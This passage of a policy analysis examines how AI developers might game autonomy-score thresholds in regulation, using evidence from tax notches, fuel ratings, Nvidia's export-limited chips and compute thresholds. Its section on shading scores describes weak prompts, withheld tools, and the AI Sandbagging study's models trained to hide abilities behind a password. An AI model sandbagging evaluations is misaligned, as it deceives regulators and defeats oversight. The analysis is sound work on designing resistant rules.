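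The policy was meant to save fuel, but heavier cars burn more of it and are more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee used the link between vehicle weight and road deaths to estimate the damage at around $1 billion a year, which they describe as a rough calculation. But in their simulations, weight-based targets were more efficient than a single target for all cars when companies couldn't trade compliance credits, because a single target would be very expensive to meet for heavy cars.

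The French and Japanese firms both made real changes, but the implications for AI differ. A developer that holds its agent at 7.9 hours resembles the French firm that stops at 49 employees, and the weaker agent may be less risky. The Japanese case is closer to a law that sets lighter duties for agents with a particular feature, such as asking users for approval. A developer could qualify by adding approval requests that users click through without reading. These would make no one safer, and could add risk if users relied on them.

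### Adjusting a product for the test

The closest precedent for a duty triggered by a test score is probably the American Gas Guzzler Tax, which depends on a car's laboratory fuel economy rating. The tax is $4,500 on a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon and $5,400 on one rated at 14.4. It drops by a similar amount at each rating ending in .5 until it reaches zero at 22.5.

In *Car Notches*, Sallee and Slemrod (2010) counted the ratings of 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009. They found 150 models with a rating ending in .5, just on the lower-tax side of a step, and 99 ending in .4, just on the higher-tax side. If carmakers did not respond to the tax, about half of these 249 models should fall on each side, and the probability of 150 or more landing on the lower-tax side by chance would be about 0.0007.

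Sallee and Slemrod checked for other explanations by looking at vehicles that the gas guzzler tax didn't affect. Light trucks with comparable ratings showed no similar bunching, and neither did cars efficient enough to avoid the tax. The bunching was strongest at the top step, where the tax disappears. Sallee and Slemrod predicted from the rest of the distribution that 57% of the cars within 1 mile per gallon of that step would be on the untaxed side, but 82% were. The step was worth $1,000, more than most others, and makers may also have wanted to avoid the official label of "gas guzzler".

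Canada provides a cleaner test because its government surprised carmakers in March 2007 with new taxes and rebates that changed in steps with fuel economy. The 2007 models already had their ratings, but makers could still adjust the 2008 models. Sallee and Slemrod matched 812 models across the two years and found that 41 moved to a better tax or rebate category and 5 to a worse one. Among models that had been just short of a better category in 2007 and whose fuel economy then changed, 26 finished just over the line and 3 finished just short of it.

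Carmakers can change a car's fuel-economy rating late in development, after seeing early test results. They can use lighter parts or low-friction oil, add panels that smooth the airflow under the car, or reprogram the engine. They can also fit a device that forces drivers of some manual cars to shift from first gear straight to fourth at certain speeds. Many drivers believe the device is there to reduce the tax, and companies sell kits that claim to disable it. With the device disabled, the car uses more fuel than its rating implies.

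Most of the other adjustments save a little fuel on the road, but Sallee and Slemrod calculated that last-minute changes around the steps cost society more than they were worth.

Under American fuel-economy rules, a carmaker can't repeat the test until it gets a good result, because it must report every valid test and the rating is their average. A law on autonomy scores could copy this rule. Carmakers may also lower the rating on a car's window label, which a few do to avoid complaints from customers. Regulators can allow this because an understated fuel rating does little harm. Letting developers lower their own autonomy scores would defeat the law's purpose, since they want low scores.

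A low score is also much easier to produce than a high one. A carmaker has to find a real improvement or exploit the test to raise its fuel-economy rating, whereas an AI developer could lower its agent's score by giving the agent poor instructions, leaving out a useful tool or stopping it early. AI developers may therefore game their scores more than carmakers game fuel-economy ratings.

### Changing only what the regulator sees

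Income tax data can be used to separate real responses from changes in reporting. In Pakistan, each tax bracket used to apply a single rate to a person's entire income, so the tax bill jumped at each threshold between brackets, known as a notch. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied all personal income tax returns filed there from 2006 to 2008. Self-employed people bunched clearly below every notch and were scarce above it. Wage earners did the same to a smaller extent.

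Kleven and Waseem compared wage earners' taxable income with the wages their employers had reported separately. An employee who understates income can change the taxable income figure but usually not the employer's figure. If all the bunching came from false reports, it would appear only in taxable income. They concluded that about two-thirds of the wage earners' response was real and the rest came from reporting.

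Under another notch in the same system, Pakistan taxed people as self-employed, at much higher rates, if more than half of their income came from self-employment. Kleven and Waseem found more people than expected just below 50% and fewer than expected just above. Some of these people may have changed the work they did, but the pattern suggests that taxpayers relabeled some of their income.

People sometimes split one thing into two to stay below a threshold. *Buenas notches* (Slemrod 2013) gives an example from Jerusalem's property tax. In one part of the city in 2010, the annual tax was 40.68 shekels per square metre for homes of up to 120 square metres, and 54.70 shekels on every square metre of a larger home. Crossing the threshold added 1,682 shekels a year. There are anecdotes of families buying two adjacent flats, each under 120 square metres, and knocking down the wall between them.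 An AI developer could do something similar by selling two agents with 7-hour horizons that pass work to each other. Legislators would need to decide whether the two agents count as one system.

The table compares these responses with what an AI developer might do.

| Case | What people changed | Effect on the harm | Similar response by an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French firms near 50 employees | Number of workers, or the number they reported | Depends on which of the two they changed | Builds a weaker agent, or reports a weaker one |
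| Japanese car weights | Weight of the car | Worse | Adds a feature that earns lighter duties |
| American fuel ratings | Small parts and settings | Slightly better, or none | Adjusts the agent to suit the test |
| Pakistani wage earners | About two-thirds real income, one-third reports | Not applicable | A mixture of weaker agents and shading |

Deliberately lowering an AI test score most resembles filing a false tax report, because it lowers the score without reducing the risk. Tax authorities catch false reports by comparing what a taxpayer declares with what an employer reports. A regulator could similarly compare a developer's test score with a second source that the developer finds harder to control, such as outside testers' results or records of how long customers' agents work without help.

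### When examiners move the score

People sometimes manipulate scores that aren't their own. New York State's high-school students must pass the Regents exams to graduate, and teachers at the students' own schools used to mark them. State rules required schools to mark some exams a second time if the score was between 60 and 64, just below the pass mark of 65. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found that New York City had many more scores just above the pass marks, and fewer just below, than a smooth distribution would have. They estimated that teachers had inflated about 40% of the scores near the cut-offs.

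Dee and colleagues think the teachers did this mainly to help their students, not to make their schools look better. The pattern was about as strong before the city and the federal government began to reward or punish schools for results.

In 2011 the state ordered schools to stop re-marking exams that had narrowly failed, and manipulation fell by about 80%. It disappeared once the city moved marking to central sites, where teachers no longer graded their own school's exams. Dee and colleagues used the reforms to measure the effects of the extra points. A student whose score a teacher had raised above the pass mark was about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate but about 10 percentage points less likely to take advanced courses, perhaps because passing hid the student's need for more preparation.

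Re-marking only the narrow failures would raise the pass rate even if every marker were honest, because it gives those students a second chance. A developer would get the same advantage if it could ask for a retest only when its agent had scored above the threshold. If the agent has a 30% chance of scoring below the threshold on any one test, it has a 51% chance of doing so at least once in two tests. A fair rule would retest agents on both sides of the threshold or retest none.

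AI evaluators also have to make judgements, such as whether an agent cheated on a task. If one or two of these would move an agent from 8.1 hours to 7.9, an evaluator who likes the developer, or hopes to work for it again, may decide in its favour without intending to deceive. The New York reforms suggest that evaluators shouldn't know how close an agent is to the threshold, and that the developer shouldn't choose who scores the agent.

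### Many people don't respond

The evidence for bunching is strong, but in most of these studies a large share of people did not respond. In Pakistan, about 90% of wage earners in ranges where they could have gained by earning less stayed in them, as did between 50% and 80% of the self-employed. If nothing had kept people from responding, bunching would have been about ten times larger for wage earners and two to five times larger for the self-employed.

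Kleven and Waseem also estimated how strongly people would respond in the long run without these obstacles. The elasticities were still modest, at about 0.1 to 0.3 for the self-employed and less for wage earners. They take this as evidence against notches, because if people who respond little to tax rates still bunch in large numbers, the notch must be creating a very strong incentive.

Studies of firms don't always find bunching. Of three that Ito and Sallee mention in a short survey, one found that American farms kept their livestock numbers down to stay under a federal threshold, and another found suggestive evidence that companies shrank to avoid the securities rules of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The third looked at the Clean Air Act, which exempts small enough plants in polluted counties. It found that firms moved to counties with looser rules, but it found no sign that they had changed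 their size.

AI developers are likely to respond more than Pakistani wage earners did. Taxpayers who had filed returns before or seemed more financially sophisticated were less likely to end up in the ranges where they lost money. A company that trains advanced AI agents has lawyers who will know exactly where the threshold is.

Some firms may not find it worthwhile to respond to a threshold. In the American data, cars that sold in larger numbers were more likely to sit on the cheaper side of a step, presumably because the cost of adjusting a design is mostly fixed. The exceptions were extremely expensive cars with very poor fuel economy, whose buyers probably didn't mind paying a few hundred dollars more. A developer with billions of dollars in revenue may similarly decide that avoiding a $6 million duty isn't worth weakening its product. If so, the bunching would come mostly from smaller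 companies with agents near the threshold.

People who do respond often miss their target. *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2024) models taxpayers who have to pick from a limited set of earning opportunities. A worker who wants to earn exactly the threshold amount may have to choose between a job that pays slightly less and one that pays slightly more. Taxpayers therefore cluster loosely on both sides of a kink. At a notch, they spread out below the threshold, and a few remain just above it.

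Because of this spreading, some of the people who responded end up outside the range that the researcher excluded when fitting the curve. The standard method then counts them as if they had not responded, so its estimate of the excess is too small. In simulations by Anagol and colleagues, the standard method underestimated the true elasticity by up to half. In South African tax records, their own method gave elasticities of 0.2 to 0.5 for small businesses at the middle and upper kinks, about twice what the standard method gave.

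Businesses that paid a tax professional clustered more tightly around the threshold than those that didn't, so they seem to have hit their targets more accurately. The standard method didn't detect this difference.

AI developers will have trouble hitting a target too, because they don't know an agent's time horizon until they have tested it. A cautious developer might aim for 7 hours to be sure of staying below an 8-hour threshold. There would then be slightly more agents than expected between 6 and 8 hours rather than a spike at 7.9, and a regulator who looked only for a spike would conclude that nobody was avoiding the law.

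Gaming is harder to detect when there are few cases. Pakistan's tax authority has records on every filer, and Sallee and Slemrod had 249 cars right beside the steps in the tax, with about 60% on the lower-tax side. With only 25 cars, 15 of them on the lower-tax side, the share would have been the same, but chance alone would put at least 15 there about 21% of the time. A regulator may see only a handful of agents near the threshold each year, so counting scores will seldom prove gaming, and the regulator will need to examine individual tests.

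### From steps to slopes

Supporters of a sliding scale expect that removing the jump will remove most bunching, and Pakistan's 2008 tax reform supports them. It let wage earners choose between the old schedule and a new one with kinks instead of notches, so those who chose whichever taxed them less no longer faced a jump. The bunching at the old notches disappeared. At the new kinks, Kleven and Waseem found either no bunching or a small amount that could have been chance.

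Other evidence suggests that bunching can persist at the point where a slope begins. Anagol and colleagues found that South African taxpayers treated the point where tax first becomes payable as if it were a notch, although the tax owed rises from zero there. Gelber and Jones found a similar pattern in the American Earnings Test, which reduces the pensions of people who keep working. People seem to think that the higher rate applies to all their income, not just the part above the threshold.

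Paperwork can also create a notch where the tax doesn't. Alosa describes a study of Finnish entrepreneurs, who don't have to file for value-added tax if their revenue is below €8,500. In 2004 the government introduced a relief scheme that replaced the jump in tax with a gradual rise. The study found that entrepreneurs who stayed below the line did so mainly to avoid the cost of filing, about €1,300, rather than the tax. Accounting for that cost reduced the estimated elasticity from 0.55 to 0.016. The jump in paperwork at the floor of a sliding scale for AI could have the same effect.

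Labels affect behavior separately from financial incentives. Alosa describes another study, of 644 points at which German pension rules change, which found that people's retirement dates responded about seven times more strongly to official retirement ages than to purely financial incentives. If a law called everything above 8 hours "high autonomy", some developers might avoid the label even if the duties rose smoothly through that point.

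A sliding scale also gives firms a reason to adjust their scores slightly at every point along it. Since 2012, American fuel-economy rules have set targets on a smooth curve, with easier targets for cars with a larger footprint (the area between the wheels). The curve has no steps for makers to bunch at, but they all gain a little by making each car slightly larger. Ito and Sallee point out that such a curve acts as an implicit subsidy for size.

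Suppose the duties cost $6 million, as in the earlier example, and understating a score by s hours costs a developer $2 million × s², perhaps through lost sales or the risk that the regulator finds out. Under the cliff at 8 hours, understating pays as long as 2s² is less than 6, so developers will understate by up to 1 hour 44 minutes. Under the sliding scale, each hour of understatement saves $1 million, so developers will understate by 15 minutes, the point at which another minute would cost as much as it saves.

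| Design | Agents whose scores developers shade | Size of the understatement | Duties avoided per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff at 8 hours | 17 | Up to 1 hour 44 minutes | $104 million |
| Tiers at 2, 4 and 8 hours | 29 | Up to 42, 60 and 73 minutes | $64 million |
| Sliding scale from 4 to 10 hours | About 60 | About 15 minutes | $15 million |

More than three times as many developers shade under the sliding scale as under the cliff, but they avoid only about a seventh as much in duties. That gap in duties avoided would be wider if shading had a fixed cost, as changes to cars seem to. Each developer on the sliding scale gains only $125,000 from shading, after its costs, so none would shade if setting up a convincing weak test cost another $200,000. About 17 developers would still shade under the cliff.

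The drawback of the sliding scale is that shading is hard to detect. Under the cliff, the regulator would count 17 more agents than expected just below 8 hours, and almost none for more than an hour and a half above it. Under the sliding scale, nearly every score would be 15 minutes too low, and the distribution would show no unusual cluster or gap. To find the shading, the regulator would have to repeat tests itself on agents across the whole range of scores.

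## Near-threshold behaviour in chips, training compute and driving automation

Thresholds for chips, training compute and driving automation are closer to the case of AI agents than those for taxes and fuel ratings. The United States restricts exports of AI chips that perform above set limits, several governments regulate models trained with more than a set amount of compute, and traffic authorities apply extra rules once a carmaker says its car drives itself. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has openly designed products to fall just below the export limits. Nobody has shown that AI developers do the same with training compute, though it would be hard to tell if they did.

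### Chips just under the export limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep them from helping its military. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing performance and exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more (summarised in Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). The data-exchange condition mattered because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly share results.

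Nvidia's A100 chip transferred data at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the rule's threshold. By early November Nvidia was producing the A800, a substitute for Chinese customers. The A800 ran at 400 gigabytes per second, according to Euronews (2022). Nvidia said the new chip "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test. The rule covered any chip that customers could program to reach 600, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) notes, so a software limit that buyers could remove wouldn't have been enough. Nvidia later made the H800 from its H100 in much the same way.

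A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by failing to meet one of them. For the H800, it slowed the connection and left the processor almost unchanged. Tom's Hardware's *The tale of Nvidia's HGX H20* reports that by late 2023 Chinese companies were training AI models on the chip without significant problems. A law that tests autonomy only above a compute threshold would have the same weakness, because a developer could avoid it by keeping either compute or measured autonomy low.

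The Bureau changed the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-transfer condition, as the National Law Review reported, and defined processing performance more exactly:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's MacTOPS multiplied by two and then by the bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion times a second the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, which counts as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers it multiplies. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

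The new rule also measures performance density, the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that without this measure, a buyer could get around the limit by buying a larger number of small chips that together match a restricted one.

The 2023 rule has two tiers. A chip is in the upper tier if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. It is in the lower tier if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. The Bureau presumes that it will refuse a licence to send an upper-tier data-centre chip to China. For a lower-tier chip, the seller can notify the Bureau, which has 25 days to review the sale and may block it.

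Reports of three new Nvidia chips for China appeared within weeks. The table compares the specifications in Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* with the rule.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Closest limit | Distance below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400, for chips with a density of at least 1.6 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | Density of 3.2, for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 | 2.2% |
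| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600, for chips with a density of at least 3.2 | 3.5% |

Each of the three chips is within 4% of a different limit, and all are below both tiers. Nvidia could have sold a chip with a TPP of 4,700 under the notification procedure, but it halved that figure to avoid the procedure. This suggests that a tier with seemingly light duties can still cause a strong response if the regulator might refuse the sale.

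The density limit was easy to meet with a large chip. Nvidia made the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 but disabled much of its computing capacity. This lowered its TPP while the area stayed the same, so its density fell too. The ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report imply that the H20 has about 15% of the TPP of the H200, a later chip with the same processor design.

Economists need hundreds of cars or tax returns to find bunching, but a few chip specifications are enough here, because manufacturers publish them and the rule sets exact limits. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) describes Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst quoted by Tom's Hardware, found the accusation of evasion laughable, since Nvidia was following the published rules. These descriptions don't conflict, because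 Nvidia did reduce the quantity that the law measured and reported it openly.

### What the limits didn't measure

The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but its memory is faster and larger. It can read 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100, and holds 96 gigabytes instead of 80. Memory often limits inference, which means running a finished model to produce answers. Patel and colleagues calculated that the H20 was over 20% faster than the H100 at inference with large language models, close to its 19% advantage in memory speed.

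The Institute for Progress, a think tank that supports stricter controls, argued in 2025 that this gap had become serious. Developers were using inference to generate training data and to train models through trial and error, so chips that were good at inference also helped to build better models. The institute recommended adding memory speed to the limits, or restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that was already under export control.

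The H20 therefore reduced one danger, fast training on Chinese soil, but left another that the rule didn't measure. A time horizon also misses some dangers. A developer could weaken its agent on the test's software tasks without reducing its skill at, for example, moving money or persuading people.

Export limits also apply to each chip separately, so they don't limit the combined computing power of many chips. According to the Institute, Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. A separate American rule forbids sending chips to China for use in a supercomputer. To stay within it, the buyers would have had to spread the chips across around 500 data centres, with fewer than about 2,700 in each. A law on autonomy might need a similar second rule for a customer who runs thousands of agents that are each below the threshold.

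The 2023 rule exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless their TPP reaches 4,800. Nvidia's L4 data-centre card and its GeForce RTX 4070 Ti gaming card both have a TPP of 1,936 in Tom's Hardware's figures, but only the gaming card could be exported freely to China. Officials said they would judge a card by its technical characteristics, whatever its maker called it. The RTX 4090, with a TPP of 5,280, was over the limit for gaming cards. Nvidia then launched a version for China, the 4090 D, with about 11% fewer processing cores. At the same clock speed, its TPP would be about 4,700, which is 2% under the limit.

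### When the government stopped relying on the line

The Commerce Department took a year to close the gap that the A800 used. The H20 lasted about a year and a half, until the government stopped its sale to China in April 2025 and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory. The H20 was still under the 2023 limits, which had not changed, but according to the Institute, the government told Nvidia that the exports broke the supercomputer rule.

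The US government changed its position twice more that year. In the summer it promised licences for the H20 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers for a 25% fee, although that chip's TPP is more than three times the upper limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the best chip in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the best exportable chip before the December decision and 3.54 times afterwards, the same ratio as under the original 2022 rule.

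Government discretion reduces the reward for falling just under a threshold, and the European Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP is meant to do the same. Discretion can be expensive for a company that relied on the published limit, as Nvidia's write-off shows. Slow revision is also a problem, because at METR's estimated growth rate, the time horizon of leading agents would grow about sevenfold in the year that the Commerce Department took to close the first gap.

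### Is there bunching in training compute?

No study appears to have found bunching below 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The best public data come from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation developers use. Its list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, 25 of them with numerical estimates. Six of those 25 lie between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If developers were avoiding the European threshold of 10^25, this range should be nearly empty.

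This is weak evidence that they weren't, since most of these models came out before the European duties began in August 2025. Only two of the 25 estimates, those for xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26, and Epoch calls the Claude estimate speculative. That is too few to tell whether some models were missing.

The estimates are also too rough to show whether a developer stopped just below the threshold. Where developers publish little, Epoch infers a model's compute from its benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A developer that stopped at 9 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the law could therefore appear anywhere from about 4 × 10^24 to 2 × 10^25. Epoch lists another 22 models that are probably below the threshold but might not be. No outside estimate of training compute could detect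 margins as small as the 1% to 4% that Nvidia left.

A regulator might not see models that fall just below a threshold. The Commission receives notifications about models that meet the threshold, but detecting bunching requires figures from both sides of it. An autonomy law that made developers report only scores above 8 hours would have the same problem. Legislators who want to know whether the threshold distorts behaviour would have to require reports of lower scores too.

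OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation had used far more than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to new methods of post-training, the stage in which developers use feedback and practice problems to improve a model already trained on enormous amounts of text. These methods had made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial text training, called pre-training. The drop looks at first like a response to the law, but Epoch AI's explanation does not mention legal thresholds.

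In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get an equally good model by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same amount on post-training as before. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, data and time. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in coding, to release something soon.

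Legal thresholds were an unlikely motive for any cut in training compute between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so OpenAI would have had to cut compute more than sixfold to get below the European threshold of 10^25, and it already had other models above that threshold. The American executive order with the 10^26 threshold was no longer in force, and California's governor signed the state's law only in September 2025, after GPT-5 came out.

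In one case, a better model used less compute than a weaker one, so compute thresholds can miss capable models whether or not anyone is trying to avoid them.

### What counts as training compute

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, a 2025 paper by Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, discusses four techniques that preserve or improve a model's abilities while using less training compute. Fine-tuning gives an existing model a small amount of extra training. Model reuse trains a new model with help from an older one, for instance by having it imitate the older model's answers. Model expansion enlarges a small trained model instead of starting again. The fourth technique lets the finished model use more computation on each answer.

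Suppose a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, then enlarges it and trains it with another 6 × 10^24. The larger model is over the European threshold if the law counts both runs, which total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but neither model is over it if the law counts only the latest run. A developer could train in two stages to save money, to stay under the threshold, or both.

Stephen Casper, Luke Bailey and Tim Schreier's *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes seven principles for counting cost and compute, meant to make gaming harder and results consistent across companies and countries without discouraging developers from reducing risks. These aims can conflict. If compute for safety training counts, a developer at 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP can stay under the threshold by skipping some of it, but if it doesn't count, the developer has a reason to label ordinary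 training as safety work.

Epoch AI gives another hard case, in which a large model writes the training data for a small one. The small model's training compute could include the compute used to train the large model, only the compute used to write the data, or neither. Legislators and regulators have settled some of these questions. California's Act counts later fine-tuning and other major modifications as well as the original run, and the Commission's guidelines include compute used to generate synthetic data.

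An autonomy score avoids most of this accounting because the test applies to the finished system. But the rule would have to specify which version of the agent counts, since a developer may sell one model with several sets of tools and the score could differ for each.

### Calling a car Level 2

The trigger in driving automation is a level that the maker declares. SAE International, an engineering association, defines the six levels. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the person must take over when alerted. Under SAE's standard, which doesn't include a test, makers assign the level according to how they intend people to use the system.

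California's rules for autonomous vehicles begin at Level 3. When Tesla and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles discussed this threshold in 2020, a company testing a car at Level 3 or above on public roads needed a permit, $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and trained test drivers. It also had to report any collision within ten days and report yearly on how often people took over from the system. A maker of a Level 2 system had none of these duties and could let ordinary customers use it immediately.

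In December 2016, Uber put self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco without a permit, arguing that they weren't autonomous under the rules because an engineer sat behind the wheel and monitored them. The department disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week. Uber moved its test to Arizona, then got a California permit the following year.

Tesla kept its system classified below the threshold, which Uber had failed to do. In late 2020 it was giving selected customers a feature that could turn corners and stop at traffic lights on city streets. In letters that the website PlainSite later obtained and published, a Tesla lawyer told the department that the feature was Level 2 and that Tesla expected the final version to be too. Tesla was selling the package as "Full Self-Driving Capability", and in January 2021 its chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors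 he was highly confident that the car would drive itself more reliably than a human that year. According to the department's notes of a call that March, Tesla's director of Autopilot software said that Musk's public claims didn't match engineering reality.

The department initially accepted Tesla's position. In January 2022 it wrote that it was reconsidering, citing software updates, videos of dangerous use and federal investigations. It isn't known to have reclassified the system as Level 3. Instead, it filed a complaint in 2022 about Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" in advertising. A judge found in December 2025 that the marketing had misled consumers, and early in 2026 the department dropped a planned suspension of Tesla's licences after the company changed its wording.

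Tesla may have classified its system correctly under SAE's definitions, since it told drivers to pay attention. The weakness of using a declared level to trigger legal duties is that a correct classification can put heavier duties on the system that can drive in fewer places. In June 2025 Tesla started a taxi service in Austin, Texas, using a version of the same software with nobody in the driver's seat and an employee in the passenger seat. Mercedes-Benz's Level 3 system, which got a California permit in 2023, carried heavier duties than Tesla's even though it worked only on certain highways, in daylight, at up to 40 miles per hour.

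Declaring a system Level 2 lowers the risk only if drivers watch the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because federal regulators thought its controls might not be enough to stop drivers misusing Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that added more warnings. In 2021 federal regulators had made the boundary between Level 2 and higher levels less abrupt by requiring reports of serious crashes involving Level 2 systems, though makers of more automated systems had to report a wider range of crashes.

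### How a developer could shade an autonomy score

The simplest way to shade a score is to put less effort into the test. METR's curve shows how little less is necessary. The odds of success on a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^b

where t is again the length of the task, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve. If b is 1 and a badly written prompt cuts the odds by the same percentage for tasks of every length, the horizon falls by that percentage too. To bring a 10-hour agent down to 7.9 hours, a developer has to cut the odds by 21%. On a 10-hour task, that lowers the chance of success from 50% to 44%. A missing tool could easily do this, and a regulator would struggle to prove that the omission was deliberate.

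A developer could also train its agent to hide abilities. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general tests. They also trained models to hide certain abilities unless the user entered a password. Such an agent would get a low score from the regulator but work normally for any customer with the password.

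Adding approval steps can lower both measures of autonomy. It lowers the declared level directly, and it lowers the test score if the test counts stopping to wait for a person as a failure. The effect on risk depends partly on which actions need approval. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of which could cause serious damage. If it asks for approval of those five, a person can examine each one properly. If it asks about all 500, the person will probably approve most without looking. Neither approach reduces the risk if the customer can switch the approvals off.

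A developer can also declare a narrower use, as a chip company does when it markets a card for games. If the restriction is only in the customer contract, it reduces risk only as far as customers obey it. A technical restriction works better. Mercedes built its speed limit into the car, so drivers couldn't use the Level 3 system at 70 miles per hour. Similarly, an agent with no access to payment systems can't make payments, even if its owner asks it to.

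| Response | What it lowers | Does the risk fall as well? |
|---|---|---|
| Building a weaker agent | Test score | Yes, for the abilities that became weaker |
| Weak prompts, tools or time limits in the test | Test score | No |
| Hiding abilities from the tester | Test score | No |
| Approval of the few dangerous actions | Autonomy level, often the test score | Yes, if people check and customers can't turn it off |
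| Approval of every action | Autonomy level, often the test score | Very little |
| Narrower use in the contract | Declared level or category | Only if customers comply |
| Narrower use through technical limits | Declared level or category | Yes, for the uses that the limits block |
| Less pre-training and better post-training | Training compute | No, if the abilities stay the same |

Two ideas in the chip export rules would make it harder to shade autonomy scores to stay below a threshold. The 2022 version covered chips that customers could program to exceed the limit, as well as those that already did. The equivalent for agents would be to test the system with the best tools and settings available to any customer, with optional approval steps switched off. Under the 2023 version, a chip with several modes is judged by the mode with the highest total processing performance (TPP). A law could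 similarly use the highest score among all the versions of an agent that a developer sells.

The third idea is to use the company's own advertising. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in its manual or brochure, and manufacturers want that figure to be large because it helps sell chips. AI developers also like to publish long time horizons. If the law used the highest score a developer had published anywhere, a developer that told customers its agent could handle 12-hour jobs couldn't tell the regulator that it could handle only seven-hour ones.

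## What measurement error does to each design

A test can put an agent on the wrong side of a threshold even when nobody has tried to game it. METR's scores have wide margins of error, and the same error leads to different mistakes in a developer's duties under a single threshold, tiers and a sliding scale.

### How large the error is

In January 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. METR calculated the interval by repeatedly redrawing its sample of tasks and runs and recalculating the estimate. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from just under 3 hours to just over 12.

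It helps to measure the error in doublings. If errors in doublings follow a bell curve, a 95% interval covers 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is

log₂(729/170) / 3.92 ≈ 0.54 doublings.

The score is then within a factor of 1.45 of the true value about two-thirds of the time. The bell curve is only an approximation, because METR's interval extends further above the score than below it. On METR's older set of tasks, the interval for the same model ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, which implies an error of 0.90 doublings.

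The newer set is more precise mainly because it has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, up from 14. But METR has timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the length of the rest. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) calculated that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. An 8-hour threshold would therefore depend on the tasks whose lengths METR knows least about.

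### One agent under three designs

Suppose the full set of duties is worth 100 points, or $6 million a year, so one point is $60,000. Under the cliff, all 100 points apply to an agent once its measured autonomy reaches 8 hours. Under the tiers, a third of the points apply from 2 hours, two-thirds from 8 hours and all of them from 32 hours. The sliding scale starts at zero at 1 hour and adds 16.7 points, or $1 million, for each doubling until it reaches 100 points at 64 hours.

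The table shows what the developer of Claude Opus 4.5 would owe at the score METR reported and at each end of the interval.

| Design | 2 hours 50 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes (reported) | 12 hours 9 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Tiers | 33 | 33 | 67 |
| Sliding scale | 25 | 40 | 60 |

There is about a one-in-seven chance that the agent's true horizon is above 8 hours. If it is, the cliff undercharges the developer by $6 million a year, and the tiers undercharge it by $2 million. The sliding scale would undercharge it by $2 million only if the agent's true horizon were about 21 hours.

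### Errors across the whole range

If agents are spread evenly over the six doublings from 1 to 64 hours, the average mistake is about the same under all three designs, just as a misplaced cliff and a misplaced sliding scale led to the same total underpayment in the earlier example. Comparing the designs on a single agent can't show which is more accurate overall, because the result depends on how close that agent is to a threshold.

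With METR's error of 0.54 doublings, that average is about 7 points. The designs differ in how many developers the mistakes affect and how large each mistake is.

| Design | Agents with the wrong duty | Size of the mistake | Average error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
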